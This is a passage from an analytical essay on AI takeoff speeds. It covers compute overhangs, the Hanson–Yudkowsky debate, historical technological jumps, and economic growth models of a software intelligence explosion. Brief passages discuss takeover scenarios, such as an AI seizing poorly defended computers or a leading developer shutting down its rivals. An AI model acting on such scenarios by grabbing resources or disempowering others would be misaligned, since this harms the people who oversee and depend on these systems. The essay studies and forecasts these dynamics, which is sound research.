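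There are at least two coherent ways to argue for a late but smooth takeoff, although Sandberg concluded that it is hard to do. One is to assume that an AGI needs a great deal of computing power. If it needs 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP per second instead of 10<sup>15</sup>, hardware has to improve by another factor of a million, which takes about four decades if performance doubles every two years. Hardware would then still be the last obstacle, and the first AGI would be both late and expensive.

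The other way is for software to improve gradually, with better algorithms reducing the computing power an AGI needs a little each year. If hardware improves too, somebody can build an AGI as soon as the available hardware meets the requirement, with almost none to spare, whether that happens in 2030 or 2080. A large overhang requires the last software advance to be big enough to take AGI from impossible at any price to cheap.

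An early takeoff could also be abrupt if AGIs can improve AI software quickly, because the first few could then multiply without new chips. Sandberg's scenario of an early, gradual takeoff assumes that better software reduces the computing power needed only slowly compared with the pace of Moore's law.

So "earlier means slower" holds if the two cases differ only in how long people wait for the last insight. It also depends on the assumption in step 2 that a project which can barely afford the first AGI can afford only a few copies. That would be true of a hand-written program or a simulated brain, but it isn't true of a system that has to be trained.

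### How many copies a training cluster can run

Training a model takes far more computation than using it. Carlsmith's example is an image-recognition network that took about 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP to train but takes about 10<sup>10</sup>, a billion times less, to classify one image. Similarly, Moravec had expected that a factory supercomputer with a thousand times a robot's computing power would do the learning, and that the factory would copy the results into every robot.

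For language models there is a standard approximation. Let *N* be the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns, and let *D* be the number of tokens it trains on. Processing a token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2*N* FLOP. In training, working out how to adjust the parameters takes a further 4*N*, so each token costs 6*N* and the whole run costs 6*ND*. Dividing the cost of training by the cost of processing one token gives the number of tokens the same cluster can process in the time that training took:

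6*ND* / 2*N* = 3*D*

The size of the model cancels out, because a larger model takes proportionally more computation both to train and to run. Suppose *D* is 30 trillion and training takes 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The cluster can then produce 90 trillion tokens in 100 days, which is about 10 million a second. If each worker generates 10 tokens a second, the cluster can run about a million workers around the clock.

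First, this leaves out the fact that chips are less efficient when a model generates text than when it trains. In training, a chip processes many tokens at once. When a model generates text, each token depends on the ones before it, and the chip spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory. For this reason, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* models input processing and text generation separately to estimate how many tokens the world's chips could produce.

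Models also often need long chains of reasoning for something a person does quickly, so 10 tokens a second may not be enough to match one worker. Experiments take up part of the cluster too. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, a leading company in late 2027 uses 6% of its computing power to run AI researchers and 35% for their experiments.

Some invented but moderate numbers show how much this matters. If chips are a fifth as efficient at generating text as at training, the million workers become 200,000. If each worker also needs five times as many tokens as the calculation assumes, 40,000 remain. If only a quarter of the cluster runs researchers and the rest runs experiments, the company has 10,000. *Counting AGIs* puts the number of human researchers behind current AI progress between thousands and tens of thousands, so even the reduced workforce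 would be about as large as the existing one, though no longer overwhelmingly larger.

Other estimates are much higher. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimate that OpenAI could run tens of millions of digital workers, though they stress that these workers can do only a narrow set of tasks. Their method resembles Chan and colleagues', except that they measure a day's work by the tokens a person "processes" while reading, thinking and writing. They also count all the chips available for running models, which can greatly outnumber those in one training cluster. *Compute Forecast* projects about a million copies that think at 50 times human speed, after large gains in algorithmic efficiency.

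Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the resources used to train a powerful AI could run millions of copies of it at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Fortune (2026) reports that he expects clusters large enough for this by about 2027. Even two million copies at ten times human speed would need 200 million tokens a second, twenty times what the cluster in the example can produce before any deductions. Amodei could still be right if an AGI takes much more computation to train, relative to its size, than the example assumes, or if later improvements greatly reduce the computation needed to run it.

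### Whether deep learning leaves an overhang

Deep learning uses computing power and data to produce software that nobody would know how to write by hand, so hardware and software are not the separate obstacles they were in Shulman and Sandberg's argument. Companies already train their frontier models on nearly the largest clusters they can get, so nobody has a large reserve of unused chips to train a far better model right away. By Sandberg's reasoning, an AGI built this way should arrive early, run in few copies, and take off gradually.

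But the training cluster is still available to run copies of the model after training ends. A reader commenting on AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* estimates that GPT-4 took about 10,000 graphics processors to train and probably needs about eight to run. The reader adds that the gap widens with scale, because a model three times as large takes nine times as much computing to train but only three times as much to run. In the formula, *D* grows along with *N*, so the 3*D* tokens that the cluster can produce grow too. Deep learning thus leaves little overhang for training but a large one for running copies.

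That second overhang may still not cause a sudden takeoff, because companies already use the chips to run models that can do part of the work. The speedup depends on how much better the first AGI is than the models it replaces, which can't be determined by counting chips. If each new model is only slightly better than the last, the AGI will replace a large workforce of systems that were nearly as good, and research will speed up only a little when it arrives. If a single training run takes a model from mediocre to expert at AI research, enough experts to fill a whole cluster will start work at once.

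The surplus outside the training cluster could also shrink, because training runs can for a while grow faster than a company's total stock of computing power by taking up more of it. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that OpenAI's stock has grown about 2.2 times a year, and notes that companies may be able to increase training compute about fivefold a year even if growth in the stock slows.

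### Whether a pause would build one up

If governments stopped companies from training larger models while chips kept improving, the training overhang that is now missing could build up. *AI pause will likely backfire* opposes a pause partly because of this kind of risk, arguing that a pause would make a fast takeoff more likely. A reader's comment on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* estimates that after a three-year pause, a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much computing power. That seems too high. The comment's example is a graphics card four times as good at running models as its predecessor, which came out about two years earlier. At that rate, three years would bring an eightfold improvement, which is still a lot to release at once.

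*Against "argument from overhang risk"* says that people who invoke overhang often don't make clear what they are arguing. A pause that leads to some catch-up growth may still help, but less than it first appears. Anyone who calls it harmful has to show that the faster progress afterwards does more damage than the delay prevents.

AI Impacts also names two conditions for rapid catch-up. First, the restriction has to end suddenly or companies have to evade it. Second, companies have to be able to jump to where they would otherwise have been. The second condition is doubtful, because developers learn from each training run how to do the next one. A run of 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP would probably go better a year after one of 10<sup>27</sup> than straight after a long break. A pause would also cost companies some of the revenue and investment that pay for larger runs.

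AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for an outside interruption followed by rapid growth back to the old trend, and found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which stalled in 1939 as war diverted industry. Engines kept improving, and once jet-powered cars began setting records in 1963, speeds rose very quickly for two years, though not quite to the old trend. For comparison, supporters of nuclear power hope that lighter regulation could make reactors about ten times cheaper, but fully catching up with the 1960s cost trend would make them a million times cheaper.

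The search suggests that full catch-up is unlikely by default. It is weaker evidence about a ban that really ends, because examples are missing partly because governments rarely lift bans completely. Another reason is that banning a technology reduces demand for its inputs, so chips would improve more slowly if AI companies stopped buying them. That applies to a ban on all AI work, but under a cap on only the largest training runs, companies would keep buying chips to run their existing models, and those chips would be available when the cap was lifted. AI Impacts suggests that a cap that rises gradually might be better than one that simply ends.

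## One system or the whole economy: evidence from historical analogy

Spare chips would let an AGI's workforce grow quickly, but several developers might have an AGI by then. In the strongest version of the intelligence explosion claim, a single AI improves itself faster than everyone else combined can improve theirs. That single AI could be millions of copies, as long as one developer controls them and keeps what they learn to itself. Alternatively, AI could speed up research everywhere and improvements could spread, so that the whole economy accelerates without anyone getting far ahead. Nobody has seen either happen, so both sides have argued from history.

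### A company that improves its own tools

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) republished a long exchange of blog posts from 2008 in which the two argued about this. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools useful for improving each other and plans to keep the improvements secret until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this could work. Tools help improve other tools all the time, but the resulting bursts of progress usually run out quickly. He counted at most three in human history that had a large and lasting effect on world economic growth.

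The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who proposed in 1962 that his team use computers to build tools that would help it build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that the team would have survived even if it had been able to see modern software. He argued that tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

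Engelbart's tools left most of the work to the same human brains, whereas an AGI would replace the brains too. This weakens the comparison, but Hanson's explanation doesn't depend on whether people or machines do the thinking. One company's AI would still have to find those thousands of small insights itself or get them from outsiders. With enough chips, it might run as a community of copies, although a million copies of one model may produce less varied ideas than a million people.

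Hanson also listed factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead. Leads grow when success depends on a few crucial choices, or when winning once makes it easier to win again. They shrink when information leaks, when competitors share standards, and when competitors need each other's products. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. He thought this largely explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team didn't. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood the term and didn't see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than people with tools.

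### Rewriting the mind that does the work

Yudkowsky's case depends on a distinction between a process that designs things and the things it designs. Natural selection stayed simple even though it produced immensely complicated animals such as cats. Cells and sex were rare examples of products that changed how evolution works. He sees a similar pattern in human history. Each discovery makes others possible, and writing and science have improved how people think, but the brain has kept the same basic structure since people invented farming.

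An AI that understood its own design could change that structure. An insight about how to think would improve the mind looking for the next insight, and nothing in the loop would stay fixed. Yudkowsky expected nothing to happen if the AI were too weak to improve itself significantly, but if it were strong enough, he expected its progress over time to look completely different from anything in the past. He answered the objection that each further step might need exponentially more work by saying that evolution doesn't seem to have needed exponentially more time for each step towards humans. He called all of this "mere analogic reasoning", good at best for qualitative predictions.

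Hanson replied that Yudkowsky was ranking the causes of growth without a theoretical argument for the ranking. The ranking put new kinds of designer, such as natural selection or human culture, first, improvements to a designer, such as sex or writing, second, and ordinary inventions last. But it does predict that the largest accelerations in history came with natural selection and human culture and that all the others were much smaller.

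### Growth in separate stages

Hanson already had figures relevant to this prediction. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted a few periods of steady exponential growth, or modes, to estimates of world output over the last two million years, and included the growth of the largest animal brains as an earlier mode for comparison.

| Growth mode | Doubling time | Faster than the previous mode by |
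|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | – |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times |
| A possible next mode | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | the same range |

The last row assumes that the next speed-up will match one of the earlier three. Foraging and farming each lasted for eight or nine doublings of output, so a mode that doubled output every two weeks would end after about four months if it lasted for as many doublings.

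On these figures, farming and industry each sped up growth about as much as the arrival of humans did, which counts against Yudkowsky's ranking. But the evidence is weak, because the figure for foraging comes from comparing economic output with brain size. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson expected the same doubling time whether the next big innovation was a self-improving AI or a series of drugs that each added five IQ points. Hanson answered that his estimate was an average over whatever might come next.

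The estimate of a week or two also depends heavily on the model, in which industry doubles every 6.3 years, faster than the economy has ever grown. Hanson explained that the world was in the middle of a slow transition, and that industry would not contribute more to the economy than the older mode until 2020. But Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, says in *Hyperbolic growth* that the latest doubling of world output took more than 20 years. In Hanson's simpler model, which just adds exponentials, industry doubles every 15 years, and the next mode could then double in anything from under three weeks to four years. In the abstract of another version, Hanson says only that the data "weakly" suggest a new mode within a century.

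Christiano's list of doubling times can also be read without separate growth modes. World output took about 1,000 years to double by the year 1000, and later doublings took roughly 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, so growth sped up fairly steadily until the 1970s and then slowed. Hanson fitted a single accelerating curve to his own data, and its average error was 10%, against 1.7% for his preferred model. But he had only 54 data points, and the early ones come from rough population estimates. One modeller, commenting on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, thinks the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may add little to verbal debate.

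Growth has clearly become more than a hundred times faster before, which is good evidence that today's rate is not a law of nature. Past transitions differed in how evenly the gains were shared. Hanson noted that our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, while farming and industry led to much less inequality between competitors. He attributed this mainly to information leaking more easily in the later transitions.

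### Returns on reinvested thinking

By 2013, Yudkowsky thought the dispute needed numbers that nobody had. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he asks how much additional thinking ability an AI gains when it uses its thinking to improve itself. He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, so the reaction sustained itself and doubled every two minutes. The doubling took that long only because 0.6% of the neutrons were delayed. Without the delay, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, even with the same average number of new neutrons from each one.

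Yudkowsky then describes three possible worlds:

- In an "intelligence fizzle", returns are so poor that millions of copies of a genius achieve only slightly more than one.
- In an "intelligence combustion", AI gradually takes over more of the world's mental work and the whole economy grows faster. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson.
- In an "intelligence explosion", one AI gets large returns quickly by rewriting its software or by buying or stealing access to existing hardware, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

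The last scenario depends as much on the delay as on the return. An AI that had to wait years for every new factory would improve slowly, like Fermi's reactor, however good its ideas were. With a large hardware overhang, it could go through many rounds of improvement before it had to wait.

Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns is human evolution. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce *Homo erectus* and far less time to get from there to modern humans. He would therefore be astonished if engineers needed eighty years to build an AI as intelligent as *Homo erectus* and another ninety to reach the human level. He concedes that selection for intelligence almost certainly became stronger, which could account for some of the speed. The argument also assumes that the stages that were easy for evolution are also easy for engineers.

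Even if returns are high, one system won't necessarily pull far ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky argues that because knowledge crosses borders, the country with the most knowledge doesn't keep increasing its lead. China could grow at 8% a year while Australia grew at 3% because China was importing knowledge that others had produced. Human ancestors, by contrast, did pull far ahead of chimpanzees, because their useful genes never reached the chimpanzees.

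Yudkowsky's extreme case of a local takeoff has few projects, secret research, and AI designs too different from each other to exchange improvements. In the opposite case, many projects build similar AIs that freely trade what they learn. This focus on sharing is close to Hanson's point about leaks, so he and Yudkowsky agree on more than the tone of their debate suggests. Human evolution fits neither case very well. Humans didn't pass their genes to chimpanzees, but they shared discoveries with each other, and no single person's brain pulled far ahead of the rest of humanity. The analogy is therefore better evidence that a large gap can open between groups that don't share with each other than that a single mind can pull ahead of everyone else.

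### Whether weaker systems come first

Christiano took over Hanson's side of the argument in a 2018 essay, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, though he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. In the passages that Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discuss, he argues that developers will build a slightly worse AI before an incredibly intelligent one. The slightly worse AI would already transform the world, and growth would be almost as fast as with the more intelligent one, so the world would not go straight from ordinary to one in which a single project has overwhelming power.

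Christiano also proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Even that would be fast growth, since doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year. Nick Bostrom, as cited by AI Impacts, defines a slow takeoff as one lasting decades or centuries. Christiano's slow takeoff could easily be what Bostrom calls "moderate", which takes months or years.

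*A slow takeoff might still look fast* works through a case in which AI can fully replace human workers and its output triples every year. With human output fixed at 100, the totals are:

| Year | AI output | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 101 |
| 1 | 4 | 104 |
| 2 | 11 | 111 |
| 3 | 33 | 133 |
| 4 | 100 | 200 |
| 5 | 300 | 400 |

Output almost doubles over the first four years, and ordinary growth in human output would make up the small shortfall. It then doubles again in one year. This just passes Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, although little seems to happen until the third year. If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, AI would have added only about an eighth to total output by the time the first one-year doubling began, and the takeoff would count as fast.

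Yudkowsky accepts that weaker versions come first but denies that their effects are nearly as large. He says chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's design but less than a tenth of its impact on the world. The Go program AlphaGo added only a little to earlier AI technology and still broke the trend in playing strength. Christiano replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, while AI developers will aim for it at every stage, so it should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky calls this an argument from ignorance. A small change to something like a chimpanzee brain produced an ability that applies to many new fields at once, so he thinks AI developers could come across a similar change.

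Christiano better explains why the gap between chimpanzees and humans is a poor guide to commercial technology, but his explanation doesn't rule out a sudden jump in AI capability. Yudkowsky grants that modern training methods, which learn shallow patterns across very large amounts of data, progress somewhat more gradually than evolution did.

World output is also a poor measure for settling this. Yudkowsky points out that an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little if approval still takes months. AI research could therefore accelerate for years inside a few companies while the economy barely changed, and the result would count as fast under Christiano's test. The test also doesn't show who owns the AI, since one company could supply all of it during a four-year doubling, or hundreds could during a one-year doubling.

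### Sudden jumps in other technologies

A more systematic approach is to count how often technologies have jumped ahead of their past trends. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which its staff updated until 2020, measures the size of a jump in years of progress at the previous rate. If a record stands at 600 units, has been rising by two a year and reaches 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

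The researchers looked for cases where a jump seemed likely. AI Impacts (2019) describes collecting about ninety suggestions, many of them from questions posted online. The study examined 38 trends in detail and found 63 events that put a trend at least ten years ahead. Only ten of these were worth more than a century of progress and also stood out clearly from the earlier trend. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, discusses what may have caused them:

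| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Building height | over 1,000 | Start of a burst of pyramid building |
| The ship *Great Eastern* | Ship size | about 400 | One engineer's ambition |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Cable replaced ships |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | The first cable had failed |
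| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Aircraft could finally fly far enough |
| George Washington Bridge | Length of span | over 100 | Unclear, perhaps a new theory of design |
| Paris Gun, First World War | Altitude | 227 | Demand for a weapon to frighten a city |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 | New physics and enormous spending |
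| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 | A missile must fly very fast to get that far |
| The superconductor YBa<sub>2</sub>Cu<sub>3</sub>O<sub>7</sub>, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 | A new class of materials |

About a third of the trends contained at least one of these large, clear jumps. That share is roughly an upper bound for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to have jumps. Chess programs and image recognition showed no jump of even ten years, but these are only two trends, and the image recognition trend covered just two earlier years.

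Several of the jumps happened when a technology crossed a threshold. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but their speed didn't count toward the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could make the trip without stopping. AI research might have a similar threshold. A system that can do every step of a research project except one still needs a person, so a small improvement that lets it do the remaining step could greatly increase what it achieves alone.

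However, jumps were more common in single features of a product, such as size, than in how well it did its job. The *Great Eastern* was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, and it lost money for years. The first transatlantic telegraph was slower than a ship for messages of more than about 1,400 words. The ability to improve AI is closer to overall performance than to a single feature, so it should be less likely to jump.

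A technology can jump far ahead of its past trend without giving its developer a large lead over rivals. The Soviet missile test of 1957 was about 500 years ahead of the old trend in speed, yet the United States first launched its own intercontinental missile that same year. The old trend was based on ships and aircraft, while both countries were developing rockets.

The study also provides little evidence about feedback, because an intelligence explosion could begin with a gradual rise in the growth rate, without a jump. Grace did find sharp changes in the rate of progress in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that someone should check. None of the ten events involved a technology that took over the research needed to improve it.

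Historical analogies can show that abrupt changes happen, that secrets and thresholds produce large gaps, and that "nothing like this has ever happened" is too strong an objection. They can't give a probability for a single runaway AI, because people did the inventing in every technological case, and evolution works without foresight.

### What a large share of the chips would change

Most of this history concerns ideas, which any number of companies can use at once, whereas a chip can do only one company's work at a time. Yudkowsky made this distinction in 2008. He noted that several actors can use a good design, but an AI that took over poorly defended computers could keep other AIs from using them.

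A few companies build today's frontier systems, each on very large clusters, and their leads over one another have usually lasted weeks or months. This matches parts of both of Yudkowsky's scenarios. The companies are few and keep much of their research secret, but their models have similar designs, employees move from one company to another, and they depend on many of the same chip suppliers.

Suppose one company has 30% of the chips used for AI research, five rivals have 14% each, and research is proportional to chips. If no company learns from another, the leader does about twice as much research as any one rival, but less than half as much as all of them together. If every idea spreads immediately, the leader can run more copies of its AI, but its software is no better than anyone else's. The leader does best when it learns from its rivals but they don't learn from it. It can then build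 on all the world's research, while its rivals have only the 70% they do themselves, even if they share everything with each other. A company with less than a third of the chips could therefore outpace all the others combined, but only for as long as it kept its ideas secret.

Faster progress also makes a given lead a larger advantage. If AI software doubles in efficiency once a year, a three-month lead is an advantage of about 19%. If it doubles every month, the same lead is an eightfold advantage. In Yudkowsky's local scenario, this effect turns a seven-day lead into a gap large enough for the leader to shut down its rivals. But the rivals go through the same acceleration three months later, and their own AI researchers may get faster at reproducing the leader's discoveries. If copying speeds up as much as discovery does, a three-month lead shrinks to about a week and the advantage stays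 at about 19%.

A big share of chips matters most if research needs large experiments, because rivals then can't make up for missing chips with cleverness. In that case the leader's progress depends on chips too, and it has to buy more from suppliers that also serve its competitors. If its AI helps Nvidia or TSMC make better chips, those companies will want to sell them to everyone. The leader could try to prevent this by designing its own chips or paying for exclusive access to factories, but other companies can bid for the factories too. One developer has the best chance of getting ahead alone through the software loop, because a discovery about software needs no supplier.

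## Growth models of the feedback loop

One developer could get far ahead through software alone only if each round of improvement makes the next one arrive sooner. A feedback loop doesn't guarantee that. Better chips already run the tools that engineers use to design better chips, as Chan and colleagues point out, but chip progress has not exploded. Economists have a standard model for comparing the strength of such a loop with the growing difficulty of new discoveries.

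### Deriving the returns to research

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995 to explain economic growth, and Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Let *L* be research effort, for example the number of researchers. Leaving out a constant that sets the units, efficiency improves at the rate

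d*A*/d*t* = *L*<sup>λ</sup> *A*<sup>1−β</sup>

The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplication. People working at the same time sometimes discover the same thing, so doubling their number may less than double progress. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, a team of fixed size would improve algorithms by the same percentage every year. If β is positive, the percentage shrinks as the algorithms get better. Dividing both sides by *A* makes this visible, because the growth rate is then

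*g* = *L*<sup>λ</sup> / *A*<sup>β</sup>

When efficiency doubles, the denominator rises by a factor of 2<sup>β</sup>, so the workforce has to grow by a factor of 2<sup>β/λ</sup> to keep the growth rate steady. Without duplication, this factor is the *k* of Yudkowsky's doubling series, the amount of research each doubling takes relative to the one before. With duplication, *k* is the factor by which the workforce must grow to finish the next doubling in the same time.

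Along this steady path, the workforce doubles β/λ times for every doubling of efficiency, so the returns to research are

*r* = λ/β = ln 2 / ln *k*

The history of chip research implies a *k* of about 1.14, which corresponds to an *r* of 5.3. Naam's quadratic difficulty gives a *k* of 4, which corresponds to an *r* of 0.5.

Now let AI do the research on a fixed stock of chips. The usual simplification is that better algorithms make AI cheaper to run by the same factor as they make it cheaper to train, so the workforce grows in proportion to *A*. Putting *A* in place of *L* gives

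*g* = *A*<sup>λ−β</sup>

The growth rate rises with *A* if λ is greater than β, that is, if *r* is greater than 1. Each doubling takes 2<sup>λ(1/*r* − 1)</sup> times as long as the last. With no duplication and an *r* of 1.2, that is about 0.89 times as long, so infinitely many doublings would take only about nine times as long as the first. With an *r* of 0.8, each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the last, and the explosion is not sustained. Algorithms still improve without limit, but their growth rate keeps falling.

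For a given *r*, duplication affects how sharply progress accelerates, but not whether it accelerates. If λ is 0.5 and *r* is still 1.2, all the doublings together take almost eighteen times as long as the first.

This gives a simple test for an explosion. When growth is steady, *r* equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency tripled every year while effort doubled, *r* would be ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this the conventional test but argues that limits on parallel research could delay an explosion. The test assumes that exponents measured over many years of growth in human research teams will still hold for millions of AI researchers working for a few weeks.

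The measured gains also came from more researchers and more chips together, whereas a software explosion would increase only the researchers.

### Adding compute for experiments

To separate researchers from chips, replace *L* in the model with a combined research input *R*. Let *L* now stand for researchers' thinking and *K* for experiment compute. A common way to combine two inputs is the constant-elasticity formula, here with equal weights:

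*R* = (½*K*<sup>ρ</sup> + ½*L*<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>

The parameter ρ determines how well one input can replace the other. Economists often report the elasticity of substitution instead, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). If ρ is negative, the inputs are complements, so each is of limited use without the other.

Set both inputs to 1 today, keep *K* fixed and let *L* grow. When ρ is negative, *L*<sup>ρ</sup> shrinks towards zero, which leaves

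*R* → (½)<sup>1/ρ</sup> = 2<sup>−1/ρ</sup>

Unlimited thinking therefore buys only a limited speed-up. At ρ = −1 the limit is 2, and at ρ = −0.2 it is 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32. The middle columns below show how quickly research approaches the limit, assuming no duplication:

| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Speed with 10 times the thinking | With 1,000 times | With a million times | Limit | *r* needed to accelerate at 1,000 times |
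|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 | 1,001 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 17 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 | 5 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 | 3 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none | 2 |

The last column matters because an explosion needs a speed-up that keeps rising, and a large speed-up may not. When *L* rises by 1%, *R* rises by only *L*<sup>ρ</sup>/(1 + *L*<sup>ρ</sup>) percent, and this fraction shrinks as thinking becomes abundant. Progress keeps accelerating only if *r*, measured with researchers and chips growing together, is above 1 + *L*<sup>−ρ</sup>. Even at ρ = 0, where there is no limit, *r* has to be above 2, because half of the research input is fixed.

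Once thinking is so abundant that *R* hardly rises any more, the growth rate falls because ideas keep getting harder to find. The limits in the table are speeds that research could approach at today's level of difficulty, and a real loop would probably peak below them.

### How tight the bottleneck is

Sceptics take values of ρ from the rest of the economy. Epoch AI, for example, cited an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing, and argued that this would end a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. Tom Davidson quotes this argument in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note for Forethought, but is not sure where the tenfold figure comes from. It may come from assuming that *r* is 3, in which case, at ρ = −0.4, acceleration stops once thinking has grown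 by a factor of 5.7.

Economic estimates of ρ range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap the speed-up at a factor of somewhere between 2 and 100. Forethought gives several reasons to expect AI research to be less constrained.

The estimates of how well labour substitutes for capital usually come from places where the ratio of the two varied by about a factor of two, whereas a software explosion would change it by many factors of ten. Estimates over longer periods also tend to show more substitution. Jones has suggested that this is because people eventually invent production methods that suit the inputs they have. Reorganising a factory to use more workers can take years, but fast AI researchers might reorganise their own work within days. In the extreme case, enough of them could do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads and need no chips for experiments. Nobody proposes this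 as a practical method, but it shows that a strict hardware limit can't hold if labour is unlimited.

Economic data also describe the effect of hiring more workers, whereas an intelligence explosion would produce smarter and faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the typical one.

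Useful experiments may also not need to grow as fast as the largest training runs. Forethought points out that training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI chips over the past ten years, so the world has been able to run fewer and fewer experiments of nearly that size, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is a good argument against the view that only such experiments matter. It is weaker against the formula above, in which growth in one input can make up for a shortage of the other, because the number of researchers and the total compute available for experiments of all sizes both rose rapidly over the same ten years.

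Forethought also finds the implied limits implausibly low. A limit of 6 means that trillions of superintelligent researchers, on today's chips, could make algorithms improve only six times as fast as now. They could surely design better experiments, stop bad ones early, test more ideas at small scale and remove waste from every part of the process. Forethought therefore considers any limit below 10 implausible and settles on a ρ between −0.2 and 0. But this works backwards, choosing ρ to fit a guess about the limit. Forethought acknowledges that someone with different intuitions can accept the low limit.

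Its best argument is that the formula describes a process that halts if one input runs out, while AI research has many routes forward. Some of them, such as writing better software around a finished model, might need few large experiments. To stop rapid progress, the bottleneck would have to block every route that leads far enough. Whether any route that needs few large experiments leads that far is an empirical question, and Epoch AI and Davidson agree that good data were missing.

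The table suggests that a bottleneck this mild would matter before AI's thinking had grown about 100,000-fold, the point at which the note concludes it would start to make much difference. With a thousand times as much thinking, research is ten times as fast at ρ = −0.2 and 32 times as fast at ρ = 0. The *r* needed for further acceleration is already 5 instead of 2. So with even a mild shortage of chips, there could be a sudden tenfold speed-up that then fades. Davidson puts the chance of a software explosion despite such bottlenecks at 10–40%. An explosion here means that effective training compute (actual compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) rises at least 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware.

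### Simulating a software explosion

Davidson built an early formal model of takeoff in *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (2023). It includes software, hardware research and growing spending on chips, and it lets AI automate part of the research before it can automate all of it. This makes the start of takeoff less abrupt, because research has already sped up by the time AI can do all of it.

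He and Thomas Houlden later studied the software loop in more detail in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). The paper simulates what happens after a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, so that 900 times as much thinking goes into research. It assumes that compute stays fixed and that the company never pauses for safety checks or legal review.

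The results depend mainly on three numbers:

- The initial speed-up says how much faster software improves once the AI systems start work. The simulation draws it from a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8.
- The returns to research, already reduced to allow for fixed compute, range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- The distance to the limits of software is between 6 and 16 factors of ten. The returns fall steadily as software approaches this limit, and reach zero when it gets there.

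Each simulated future uses one sampled value for each parameter. In about 60% of them, more than three years of AI progress happen within one year, and in about 40%, that much happens within four months. In about 20%, more than ten years of progress happen within one year. "Three years of progress" means progress at the recent pace from software and compute together. Forethought assumes that software contributed half of that progress, so software alone has to make six years' worth of gains at its recent pace to match this.

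In an example run with moderate values, software efficiency used to double every three months and the initial speed-up is 8, so the first doubling takes about 11 days. Returns start at 1.2, the limit is 36 doublings away, and a doubling of thinking raises the pace of research by a factor of √2. Each doubling is faster than the last for about two months, and the fastest takes nine days. By then the returns have dropped to 1, and progress begins to slow. Software doubles about 22 times in the first year, which equals five and a half years of software gains at the old pace, or a little under three years of overall AI progress.

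If progress had stayed at eight times its old pace for the whole year, software would have doubled 32 times. In this run, the feedback loop therefore speeds progress up less than the approaching limit slows it down, and most of the speedup comes from the initial jump. An explosion needs higher returns or a more distant limit. With starting returns of 3, for example, progress keeps accelerating for two-thirds of the distance to the limit instead of one-sixth.

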